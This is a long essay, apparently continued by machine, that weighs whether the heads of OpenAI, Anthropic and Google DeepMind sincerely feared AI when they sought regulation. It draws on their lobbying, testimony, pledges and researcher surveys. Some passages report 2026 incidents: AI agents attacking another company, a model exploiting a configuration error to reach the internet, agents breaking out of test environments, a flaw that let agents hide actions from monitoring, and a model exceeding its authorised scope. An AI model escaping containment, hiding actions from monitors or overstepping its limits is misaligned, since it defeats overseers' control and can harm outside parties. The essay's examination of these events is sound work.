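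Founders often want independence from the company that bought them, whether or not they fear extinction, so DeepMind's attempt to gain it is weak evidence of such fear. The request for control of AGI is stronger evidence. AGI was so remote in 2014 that the clause had no commercial value, which suggests that Hassabis took the prospect seriously. But he stayed after Google refused, and in 2023 he took charge of a merged unit with commercial responsibilities. He could have resigned in protest, though he would have given up a lot. He might answer that Google would then have built the same systems without him.

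### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it intended to release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

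During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own settings, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, resumed training on 1 October, and told the public three weeks later.

The pause resembles the one that Altman predicted to the Senate in 2023, and OpenAI ended it when it judged its defences ready, not on a fixed date. OpenAI's record is mixed on the independent audits that Altman also requested. It let the safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal systems in a pilot review, and they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*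 (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, about a seventh of the six months that the 2023 open letter had requested, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company lost whatever the new model would have earned. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only that month.

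Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By then it had dropped its pledge to pause, so it accepted these interruptions without having promised to.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's shares

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Its contract with Accenture costs $200 million a year, or about 0.6 per cent of revenue at the rate for the first half of 2026. A slower pace would cost far more, and Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals and governments agreed. A sincere believer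 who accepted the race argument would make this kind of conditional offer, but an executive who expected the others to refuse could also make it safely.

Two months later Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised $81 billion, more than any previous share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the company has also committed about $900 billion to secure computing power and data centres. These commitments are harder to reconcile with the essay than the share sale is. A company that hopes to slow down takes a large risk by promising to buy so much computing power, although it will need some of it to serve existing customers. Some safety advocates signed an open letter calling the sale a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good".

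Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Such disclosures have some legal consequence, because a company can face lawsuits for hiding a serious risk. But it is unlikely to face one for listing too many risks, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to include the warning whatever Amodei believed.

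The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that Amodei had about 240.6 million shares before the sale. At the first day's closing price of $97.17 they were worth roughly $23 billion, so he would keep nearly $5 billion. If he keeps the pledge, it will be strong evidence against greed as a motive, but much weaker evidence against a wish for influence. A company that the founders control is to hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders, while an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints some of the directors. This arrangement could let Amodei put safety before profit when investors object, or equally ignore investors who think he is being reckless.

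Altman told Vanity Fair in September that OpenAI would put its mission before its share price after it goes public, and that if the price fell, "Then it falls." He has also ruled out a listing in 2026. The remark about the price is easy to make before OpenAI has publicly traded shares, and Anthropic's success puts pressure on OpenAI to hurry.

### What conduct in 2026 says about belief in 2023

Almost any chief executive would pause to look for the cause after his company's AI agents broke into another business. He would have to consider lawsuits, customers, investigators and his own systems, even if he had never worried about extinction. If 95 in 100 executives who had feared AI in 2023 would pause after such an incident, and 80 in 100 of those who had not, a pause would raise the odds that an executive had feared AI by a factor of only about 1.2. A refusal to pause would have been stronger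 evidence. It would have cut those odds to a quarter of their earlier value, because only 5 in 100 of the first group would refuse, compared with 20 in 100 of the second.

Beliefs can also change in three years. An executive who only pretended to be afraid in 2023 might have been truly afraid by September 2026, when his own agents were escaping from their test environments. Amodei's essay and Altman's support for it are therefore better evidence of what they thought in 2026 than of why they asked for regulation in 2023. The same is true of evidence against them. If Anthropic dropped its pledge because competition changed Amodei's mind, his 2023 testimony could still have been sincere.

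Small sacrifices made in private would reveal more about the executives' sincerity. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). She did not believe he was telling the truth. Submitting a model to an existing board is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and a rival's progress is a poor excuse for misleading a colleague about it. If Murati is right, Altman avoided a precaution that even a mildly worried executive could have taken, and this counts against him more than his refusal of a six-month pause.

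## What the companies lobbied for when laws were drafted

A law binds a company more firmly than an internal safety board, which the company can overrule. An executive who wants regulation for safety should therefore support workable rules that bind his own company, even if he would have written them differently. Between 2022 and 2026, legislators in Europe and the United States gave the three executives several chances to support such rules.

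The main weakness of this test is that someone who sincerely wants regulation can still think a particular bill is bad. Fear of AI is itself a reason to dislike a law that gives safety staff pointless paperwork. But if an executive says he is waiting for a federal law or better tests, critics can check whether he supports them when he gets the chance. Employees also did most of the lobbying, so a company's position shows what its chief executive was willing to accept, which was not always what he wanted.

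### Europe's AI Act

OpenAI staff first met European Commission officials in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which would place strict duties, such as transparency and human oversight, on any system it classed as high-risk. Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's record of the meeting for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The three OpenAI employees worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems, such as the language model GPT-3, as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what kind of regulation they wanted.

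In a seven-page white paper sent to officials in September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The company opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work, and said a separate duty to label such material was enough. It asked for exceptions in education and employment, so that a company could use AI to draft a job description, or a teacher could use it to draft exam questions, without triggering the strict duties. It also wanted developers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment.

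OpenAI got most of this. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Developers of "foundation models", the Act's name for powerful general systems, had a shorter list of duties, which were to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same changes, so nobody can tell how much difference OpenAI made.

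In May 2023, the month he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He later said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI replied to Perrigo's article that European policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, that the draft had changed a great deal since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

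Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and then refused when they tried to make its own safety measures compulsory. The timing makes this complaint less damaging, because OpenAI wrote its white paper eight months before Altman's testimony. The dispute was also about uses such as hiring and teaching, not extinction, and a person who fears superhuman machines can sincerely think that strict rules for drafting exam questions are a waste of effort. Altman was at least consistent, since his licensing proposal also spared current products.

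OpenAI's omissions are more awkward for Altman. He had been calling superhuman machines a threat to humanity since 2015, and his company had access to the people writing the most comprehensive AI law in the world. Yet none of the requests Perrigo describes was for stricter rules on dangerous future models. This is slight evidence for the strategic reading, and it fits the charge of diversion best, since a company that wanted to keep its current products lightly regulated would have made the same requests.

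### SB 1047

A 2024 California bill was a better test because it dealt with catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a plan for preventing disasters, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, one co-sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund is the political arm of the group that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. The bill would have applied to all three of their companies.

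On 21 August, OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill (OpenAI 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the company supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to make the rules. He argued that biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few available experts. He also argued that engineers might leave California and that differing state laws would slow the country in its competition with China.

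Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly exaggerated, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement powers to the state's attorney general and a new state board. But he did not say that any of the bill's duties were unworkable for OpenAI. Kwon also listed three federal bills that the company supported, which he said would back a government institute for AI safety, widen access to computing for research, and pay for education. None of them would have imposed duties on OpenAI like those in SB 1047. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers wrote their own letter criticising the company's stance.

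Anthropic's position was more complicated. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told a committee of the California Assembly that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all of its amendments. It objected mainly to letting the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had happened. Anthropic had spent months on its own safety policy, and the first time it applied the policy to a product it found many ambiguities. It thought that a state agency would probably do worse, and proposed three rules in place of the bill's approach:

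1. Developers must publish a safety plan, but the state does not decide what goes into it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state can punish a company for having no plan or for lying about whether it follows the plan, and can step in if a catastrophe is imminent.
3. If a catastrophe does occur and a weak plan contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even if someone else misused the model.

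This was less than Amodei had asked of Congress a year earlier, when he wanted to require every new model to pass safety tests before release. Under Anthropic's amendments, a company could have written a weak plan and followed it without breaking the law. Several smaller requests also suited Anthropic. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, narrower protection for whistleblowers, and no power for courts to order a model's deletion.

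The third rule is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic argued that AI developers, unlike laptop makers, can train their products to refuse to help terrorists, and so have a duty to try. A company that only wanted to limit its costs would not normally volunteer to share the blame for other people's crimes. But it would pay only after a disaster, when it could expect lawsuits anyway.

Legislators adopted many of the amendments and rejected many others. Amodei then signed a second letter, on the same day as OpenAI's, in which Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Amodei expected the burden on companies like his to be manageable. He also answered OpenAI's main argument, probably without having seen it, writing that federal rules might be better in theory but that he was concerned Congress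 would not act in time. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

Google also objected. Its head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote in June that the bill would undercut innovation while doing little about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta sent Wiener its concerns too, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Hassabis wrote none of these letters, and a company of Google's size has many reasons to dislike a state law, so Google's stance is weak evidence about him. But he did not get his employer to support a bill designed to prevent the kind of disaster he had warned about.

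People outside the companies also opposed the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that she rarely gave the California legislature her views but felt obliged to this time. A later letter from House Science Committee Democrats lists eight Californian members of Congress, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, who had written to Newsom about AI legislation. Some of them represented districts with many technology companies, so they were not entirely neutral. But they had no AI labs of their own to protect, and their opposition makes it more plausible that an executive who feared AI could also have disliked the bill.

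OpenAI's opposition is moderate evidence for the strategic reading, but against LeCun's version of it. A company that wanted strict rules to shut out its rivals would not have campaigned against one of the few strict rules on offer. The opposition fits better with a company seeking the weak rules that most experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared. Anthropic's conduct is mixed. It helped to weaken the bill, but then told the governor that the weakened bill was probably worth having, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were all objecting and it could have kept quiet without losing anything.

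### Altman's two testimonies

Kwon had argued that frontier AI needed federal rules, and Altman had a chance to ask for them when he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A new agency should license work above a threshold and be able to withdraw the licence | Approval before release would be "disastrous" |
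| Standards | The agency should set safety standards and tests | Standards from NIST would be helpful, but "I don't think we need it" |
| What he feared | That the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" | That regulation "could go too far and have really bad consequences" |
| What the country needed | Licences, tests and independent audits | Chips, electricity, data centres and rules that do "not slow us down" |

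Altman's answers in 2023 and 2025 don't completely contradict each other. In 2023 he wanted licences only for future systems, and a senator in 2025 may have meant a much wider scheme. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* reports that when Senator Brian Schatz asked him whether self-regulation was enough, he said, "No, I think some policy is good." He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk.

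By his second testimony, OpenAI was two years closer to the systems Altman had wanted an agency to license, so by his own earlier argument the case for that agency should have been stronger. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, counted dozens of references to AI safety in his first testimony and none in his second. She added that about half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer.

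Altman explained his change of mind by saying that he had become more afraid of excessive regulation "as I've learned more about how the world works". This may be true, since Europe had meanwhile passed its AI Act, and a chief executive who has dealt with many regulators may well have come to think less of them. But he did not tell the senators what he had learned or why the danger no longer justified a licence.

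The politics had also changed. A Democrat chaired the 2023 hearing, and the senators wanted to know how to restrain AI. The 2025 chairman, Ted Cruz, was a Republican who wanted to beat China and avoid European-style rules. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Someone who sincerely wanted a licensing agency might have kept quiet about it before that committee, because he had no chance of getting one. But he would have had less reason to call government approval disastrous, which made an agency even less likely.

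Suppose that 90 in 100 self-interested executives would have opposed SB 1047, and 50 in 100 frightened ones. Of those opponents, suppose 90 in 100 of the self-interested and 60 in 100 of the frightened would also have rejected federal approval. Together, the two refusals would multiply the odds of the strategic reading by 1.8 × 1.5, or about 2.7. The second refusal adds less than the first because an executive who had honestly come to distrust regulation would have rejected both. The figures are guesses, but this is one of the larger shifts in Altman's record. His 2025 testimony, like his first, suited its audience.

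### State laws and the money behind them

The same month, Republicans on a House committee proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing any law that regulated AI models. Thezvi pointed out that they offered no federal law to replace the state ones. Lawyers call blocking state laws in this way pre-emption. Whether someone accepts pre-emption by itself is a good test of whether they want federal rules or no law at all, because anyone who prefers one strong national law to fifty different ones should want the national law first.

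In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from the hundreds of bills before state legislatures, in return for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government. Google also asked for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article that June, and asked Congress to make companies publish their safety practices instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

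Amodei's opposition to the ban counts in his favour, because the ban would have freed Anthropic from state laws, and an executive who only wanted to look responsible could have let other people fight it. OpenAI's request counts against Altman. The company had told Wiener that it opposed a state law because it wanted a federal one, but seven months later it asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary measures.

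Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic also helped pass several later state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. He describes them as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. The laws did bind Anthropic, but it was already publishing much of this voluntarily, so they required more change from its less careful rivals. A purely self-interested executive might also have supported them, so Anthropic's support is only slight evidence of concern.

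OpenAI was less supportive of SB 53 while legislators were still debating it. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to let companies satisfy the state's requirements by complying with European or federal arrangements instead. By July 2026 it had come to support the state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws that could together form a national standard, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". He wanted other states to copy those laws without adding to them, and he still thought states should stay out of national security.

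OpenAI's change of position could reflect either sincere concern or strategic interest. Three states had already acted, so a company that disliked regulation had good reason to present their laws as the most anyone should ask for. But Lehane also endorsed the independent audits that Illinois had introduced, and Altman had asked for audits in 2023.

People on both sides also spent money on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigns against strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

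Brockman made his donation personally, so it is poor evidence about Altman but better evidence about Brockman himself, who had co-written the 2023 post in which OpenAI called for an international body to inspect AI systems. He could say that he still wanted national and international rules and opposed only state ones, but Bores's law was mostly about disclosure, a much milder requirement than inspection. Anthropic's donation is consistent with sincere concern, but $20 million is a small sum for the company, and allies in the legislature could also help it influence the wording of laws.

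### The proposals of 2026

Altman began asking for international regulation again in early 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quoted him saying that the world might need "something like an IAEA" for AI and that safeguards were urgent. That summer, all three executives published proposals within about five weeks. By then, officials had become alarmed at what new models could do in cyberattacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the U.S. government intervened twice during the same weeks to restrict or delay models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

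Amodei's essay came first, on 10 June. He wanted an independent body to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a dangerous model or have it withdrawn, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) called this far more aggressive than most proposals. Amodei also said that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

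Altman raised the idea of a forum on global standards with heads of government at the G7 summit on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He set it out in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him describing a US-led body that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Members would get access to American models, so the forum would also help OpenAI find customers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments and civil society should help set the standards, and that the standards should be enforceable.

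Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American stockbrokers and overseen by a federal agency. At first, laboratories would voluntarily share their most advanced models with the body up to 30 days before release. If its tests proved reliable, a model would then have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to see it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

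The plans differ most in what happens to a model that fails its tests. Amodei would let the government block its release from the start. Under Hassabis's plan, the laboratory could still release it until the voluntary period ended. OpenAI published a more detailed blueprint for federal rules eight days before Amodei's essay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observed that the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block a release at all. The licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have done so. OpenAI was therefore asking for a weaker regulator than Altman had, at a time when its models were much more capable.

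Hassabis moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 he wanted to begin with a panel that writes reports, but three years later he wanted compulsory tests and a possible slowdown within a fairly short time. He would have had little reason to strengthen his request if he had been using talk of regulation to avoid real regulation. But the industry would pay for the standards body he proposed, and the laboratories would at first help write its tests. Stigler would have expected the companies to like this arrangement.

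Competitors also gave up little by supporting the proposal, because the body had a good chance of being created anyway and would start with voluntary tests. Fortune (2026) listed Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, among the people who welcomed it. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, as noted by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three specialists in technology policy.

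Amodei's 2024 letter to Newsom makes his later proposal better evidence of concern. In the letter he objected to detailed rules, arguing that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. He added that such rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and mentioned aerospace as an industry where they do work. Twenty-two months later he asked for rules modelled on aviation. If he had been inventing an excuse in 2024, he would have been more likely to find a new one when the time was up. Altman had a similar opportunity in May 2025 to ask the Senate for the federal rules that OpenAI said it preferred, but he argued against the strictest of them.

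Amodei also had commercial reasons to want a formal system by 2026. Officials were already holding up releases case by case, and David Sacks, one of the president's advisers, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. The law Amodei asked for would have set out four risks and guarded against political favouritism, which would have protected Anthropic from an official with a grudge. Axios added that the three companies already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Any of the plans would have given them this advantage, but only Amodei's let the government stop his company's products immediately.

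On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This was closer to Altman's 2023 Senate testimony than to his 2025 testimony. But the call came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI badly needed to reassure the public and the government, so it is weak evidence that he had wanted such rules all along.

| Company | Law or proposal | Position | Would it have bound the company? | Reading that better predicted the position |
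|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022 | Opposed classing general-purpose systems as high-risk | Yes | Strategic, slightly |
| OpenAI | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it and asked for federal rules | Yes | Strategic |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed the July version, then judged that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the costs | Yes | Strategic for the July demands, concern for the August letter |
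| Google | SB 1047, 2024 | Objected | Yes | Strategic, but weak evidence about Hassabis |
| OpenAI | Federal protection from state laws, 2025 | Asked for it, with voluntary cooperation in return | No, it would have removed duties | Strategic |
| Google | Federal protection from state laws, 2025 | Wanted federal legislation to prevent a patchwork | Depends on the federal law | Either |
| Anthropic | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed | No, it would have removed duties | Concern |
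| Anthropic | SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Supported | Yes, at little extra cost | Concern, slightly |
| OpenAI | SB 53, 2025 | Asked for other ways to comply, and praised the law a year later | Yes | Strategic, slightly |
| OpenAI | Federal blueprint, June 2026 | Proposed it | Yes, but the evaluator could not block a release | Either |
| Anthropic | Aviation-style testing, June 2026 | Proposed it | Yes, and the government could block a release | Concern |
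| Google DeepMind | Standards body, July 2026 | Hassabis proposed it | Not at first, and later yes | Concern, slightly |

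## People who shared the belief or the interest, but not both

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all said that AI was dangerous, and all three ran AI companies, so their own records can't show how they would have behaved with only the belief or only the company. Other people's behaviour gives some idea. Many academics and former employees warned about AI although they had much less to gain from regulation, while several large companies with AI businesses did not warn of extinction.

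A commercial stake was not necessary for the warning if people with nothing to sell also gave it, and was not sufficient if companies with plenty to sell kept quiet. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, because people choose their employers partly for what they already think about AI.

### Signatories without an AI company

Of the first 50 people on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories, 20 worked for companies that develop AI and 22 for universities or research institutes, judging by their listed jobs. The other eight included a congressman, Ted Lieu, and a former United Nations official for disarmament, Angela Kane. Some of the academics were famous computer scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The academics also included the climate scientist Alan Robock and the law professor Laurence Tribe, neither of whom would have earned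 anything from a licensing scheme for AI models.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the statement should be taken seriously because many of the experts who signed it were independent of industry. This is a reasonable argument about the danger, but about motive it shows only that people could sign for reasons other than profit, not that Altman did.

The job titles are also a rough guide to independence. Peter Norvig appears as a fellow at Stanford, but previously directed research at Google. David Silver appears as both a professor and an employee of Google DeepMind.

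The charge of entrenchment is a poor fit for Emad Mostaque, one of the company signatories. He ran Stability AI, which published models for anyone to download, so strict rules on open models would have hurt his business. Signing did not commit him to such rules, but he had little reason to spread fear to bring them about.

People who shared the executives' fear did not always favor the same remedy. Bengio, who had no product that a pause would delay, supported the pause letter of March 2023. Gary Marcus signed it too, though he told the Senate that he took it "spiritually not literally", as CIO Dive reported. Altman rejected the pause, and neither Amodei nor Hassabis signed the letter. One would expect this difference if commercial interest affected which rules the executives favored.

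Bengio testified alongside Amodei in July 2023, and in his prepared statement he asked for licences, independent audits and restrictions on systems that posed unacceptable risks. Someone who feared AI but had no company to protect could therefore want something close to Altman's licensing proposal.

### People who left

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and already famous, so he gave up less than a younger employee would have, but his departure suggests that working for an AI company can make it harder to warn people. He has not softened his warnings since. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

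That same month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the fear among people building AI was "not a marketing stunt". According to International Business Times, he had heard executives admit in private to fears that they toned down for reporters. He also accused the companies of playing down how powerful their systems might become, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

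Coxon's account is useful because he was attacking the companies and had no obvious reason to make their leaders look sincere. If executives really sound calmer in public than in private, they are playing down their concern rather than exaggerating it for promotion. But Coxon did not name the executives, and he was describing 2026, when AI was far more capable than when Altman testified. He also wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were locked in a race, while many at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed them.

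Some employees who stayed agreed about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not slow down together. Estimates this far apart don't look like a shared sales message, but they also show how little evidence supports any of them.

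Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory paid her.

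These people also disagree about the race argument. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. But he thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement, and says each could stop on its own. So a person can be very frightened without accepting the argument that all three companies used to justify continuing. His example doesn't show that the executives accepted the argument for money, although it was convenient for them.

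Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams were over-represented. Also, people who resign over safety don't always give up their stake in AI. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded a rival company, as Amodei had done earlier.

### What researchers said when nobody was watching

People who weren't worried had no reason to sign a warning or resign over safety, so those who did either can't show how common the fear was. Surveys are a better measure. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

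Some respondents to the survey estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the average to 16.2 per cent. Other respondents answered a version of the question that mentioned only disasters caused by people losing control of AI. Their median was higher, at 10 per cent, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The answers show that many researchers took the danger seriously, but they are too inconsistent to measure it.

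Researchers in universities and in industry gave the same median estimate of the danger, 5 per cent. If working for a company generally made people exaggerate the danger, the industry figure should have been higher. This is fairly good evidence about ordinary employees, who answered anonymously and were not addressing legislators. It is weaker evidence about chief executives, since few of the industry respondents ran a leading laboratory or stood to gain from licensing.

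The 15 per cent response rate could have biased the results, and some critics thought them alarmist, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests. Grace replied in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that nearly everyone who began the survey finished it. She accepted that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part. But her best answer is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, since such people are unlikely to have taken part in order to spread a warning.

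Question wording may be a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey, the one Scott Alexander cited, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The response rate fell to 10 per cent, and the analysis covered 1,580 researchers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Because the leading laboratories now publish less of their research, their staff were probably under-represented, which makes the survey more useful as evidence of what people without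 the executives' stake believed.

Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think an existential catastrophe is possible and support precautions against it, yet worry more about other problems.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about a catastrophe. Reading about the danger may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may read more about it.

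These surveys make the executives' belief unsurprising. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Someone who knew only that Altman worked in AI could reasonably have thought there was a fair chance he held this view. He had also founded a company to build AGI, so he probably expected AI to become more powerful than most researchers did.

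The surveys are much less informative about why Altman asked for regulation. In 2023, about 35 per cent of respondents thought slower progress would be best for humanity, 27 per cent preferred the current speed and 38 per cent wanted it faster. Researchers who believed in the danger evidently did not agree on one policy, and many people who did not run a company would have opposed a pause. Altman's refusal of the pause is therefore weaker evidence of a commercial motive than the contrast with Bengio suggests.

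By late 2025, it was also common for experts to want rules for AI companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts said the most responsibility for dealing with the risks of AI should fall to general-purpose AI developers and the bodies that govern them.

### What academics and safety groups had to gain

People without an AI company still had interests, since warnings about AI can bring researchers grants, audiences and influence over policy. Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report and addresses legislators. Hinton helped to invent the technology, so the warning also makes his life's work seem more important, though few scientists would want their work to be important for this reason.

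Safety organisations depend more directly on concern about AI, because donors would have little reason to support them if the danger turned out not to be real. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk and has family ties to Anthropic's leaders, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace says such work has been easy to fund, so she had little reason to please a particular donor. She was defending her own survey, but she and her colleagues had registered their analysis in advance, which left them less room to choose convenient results.

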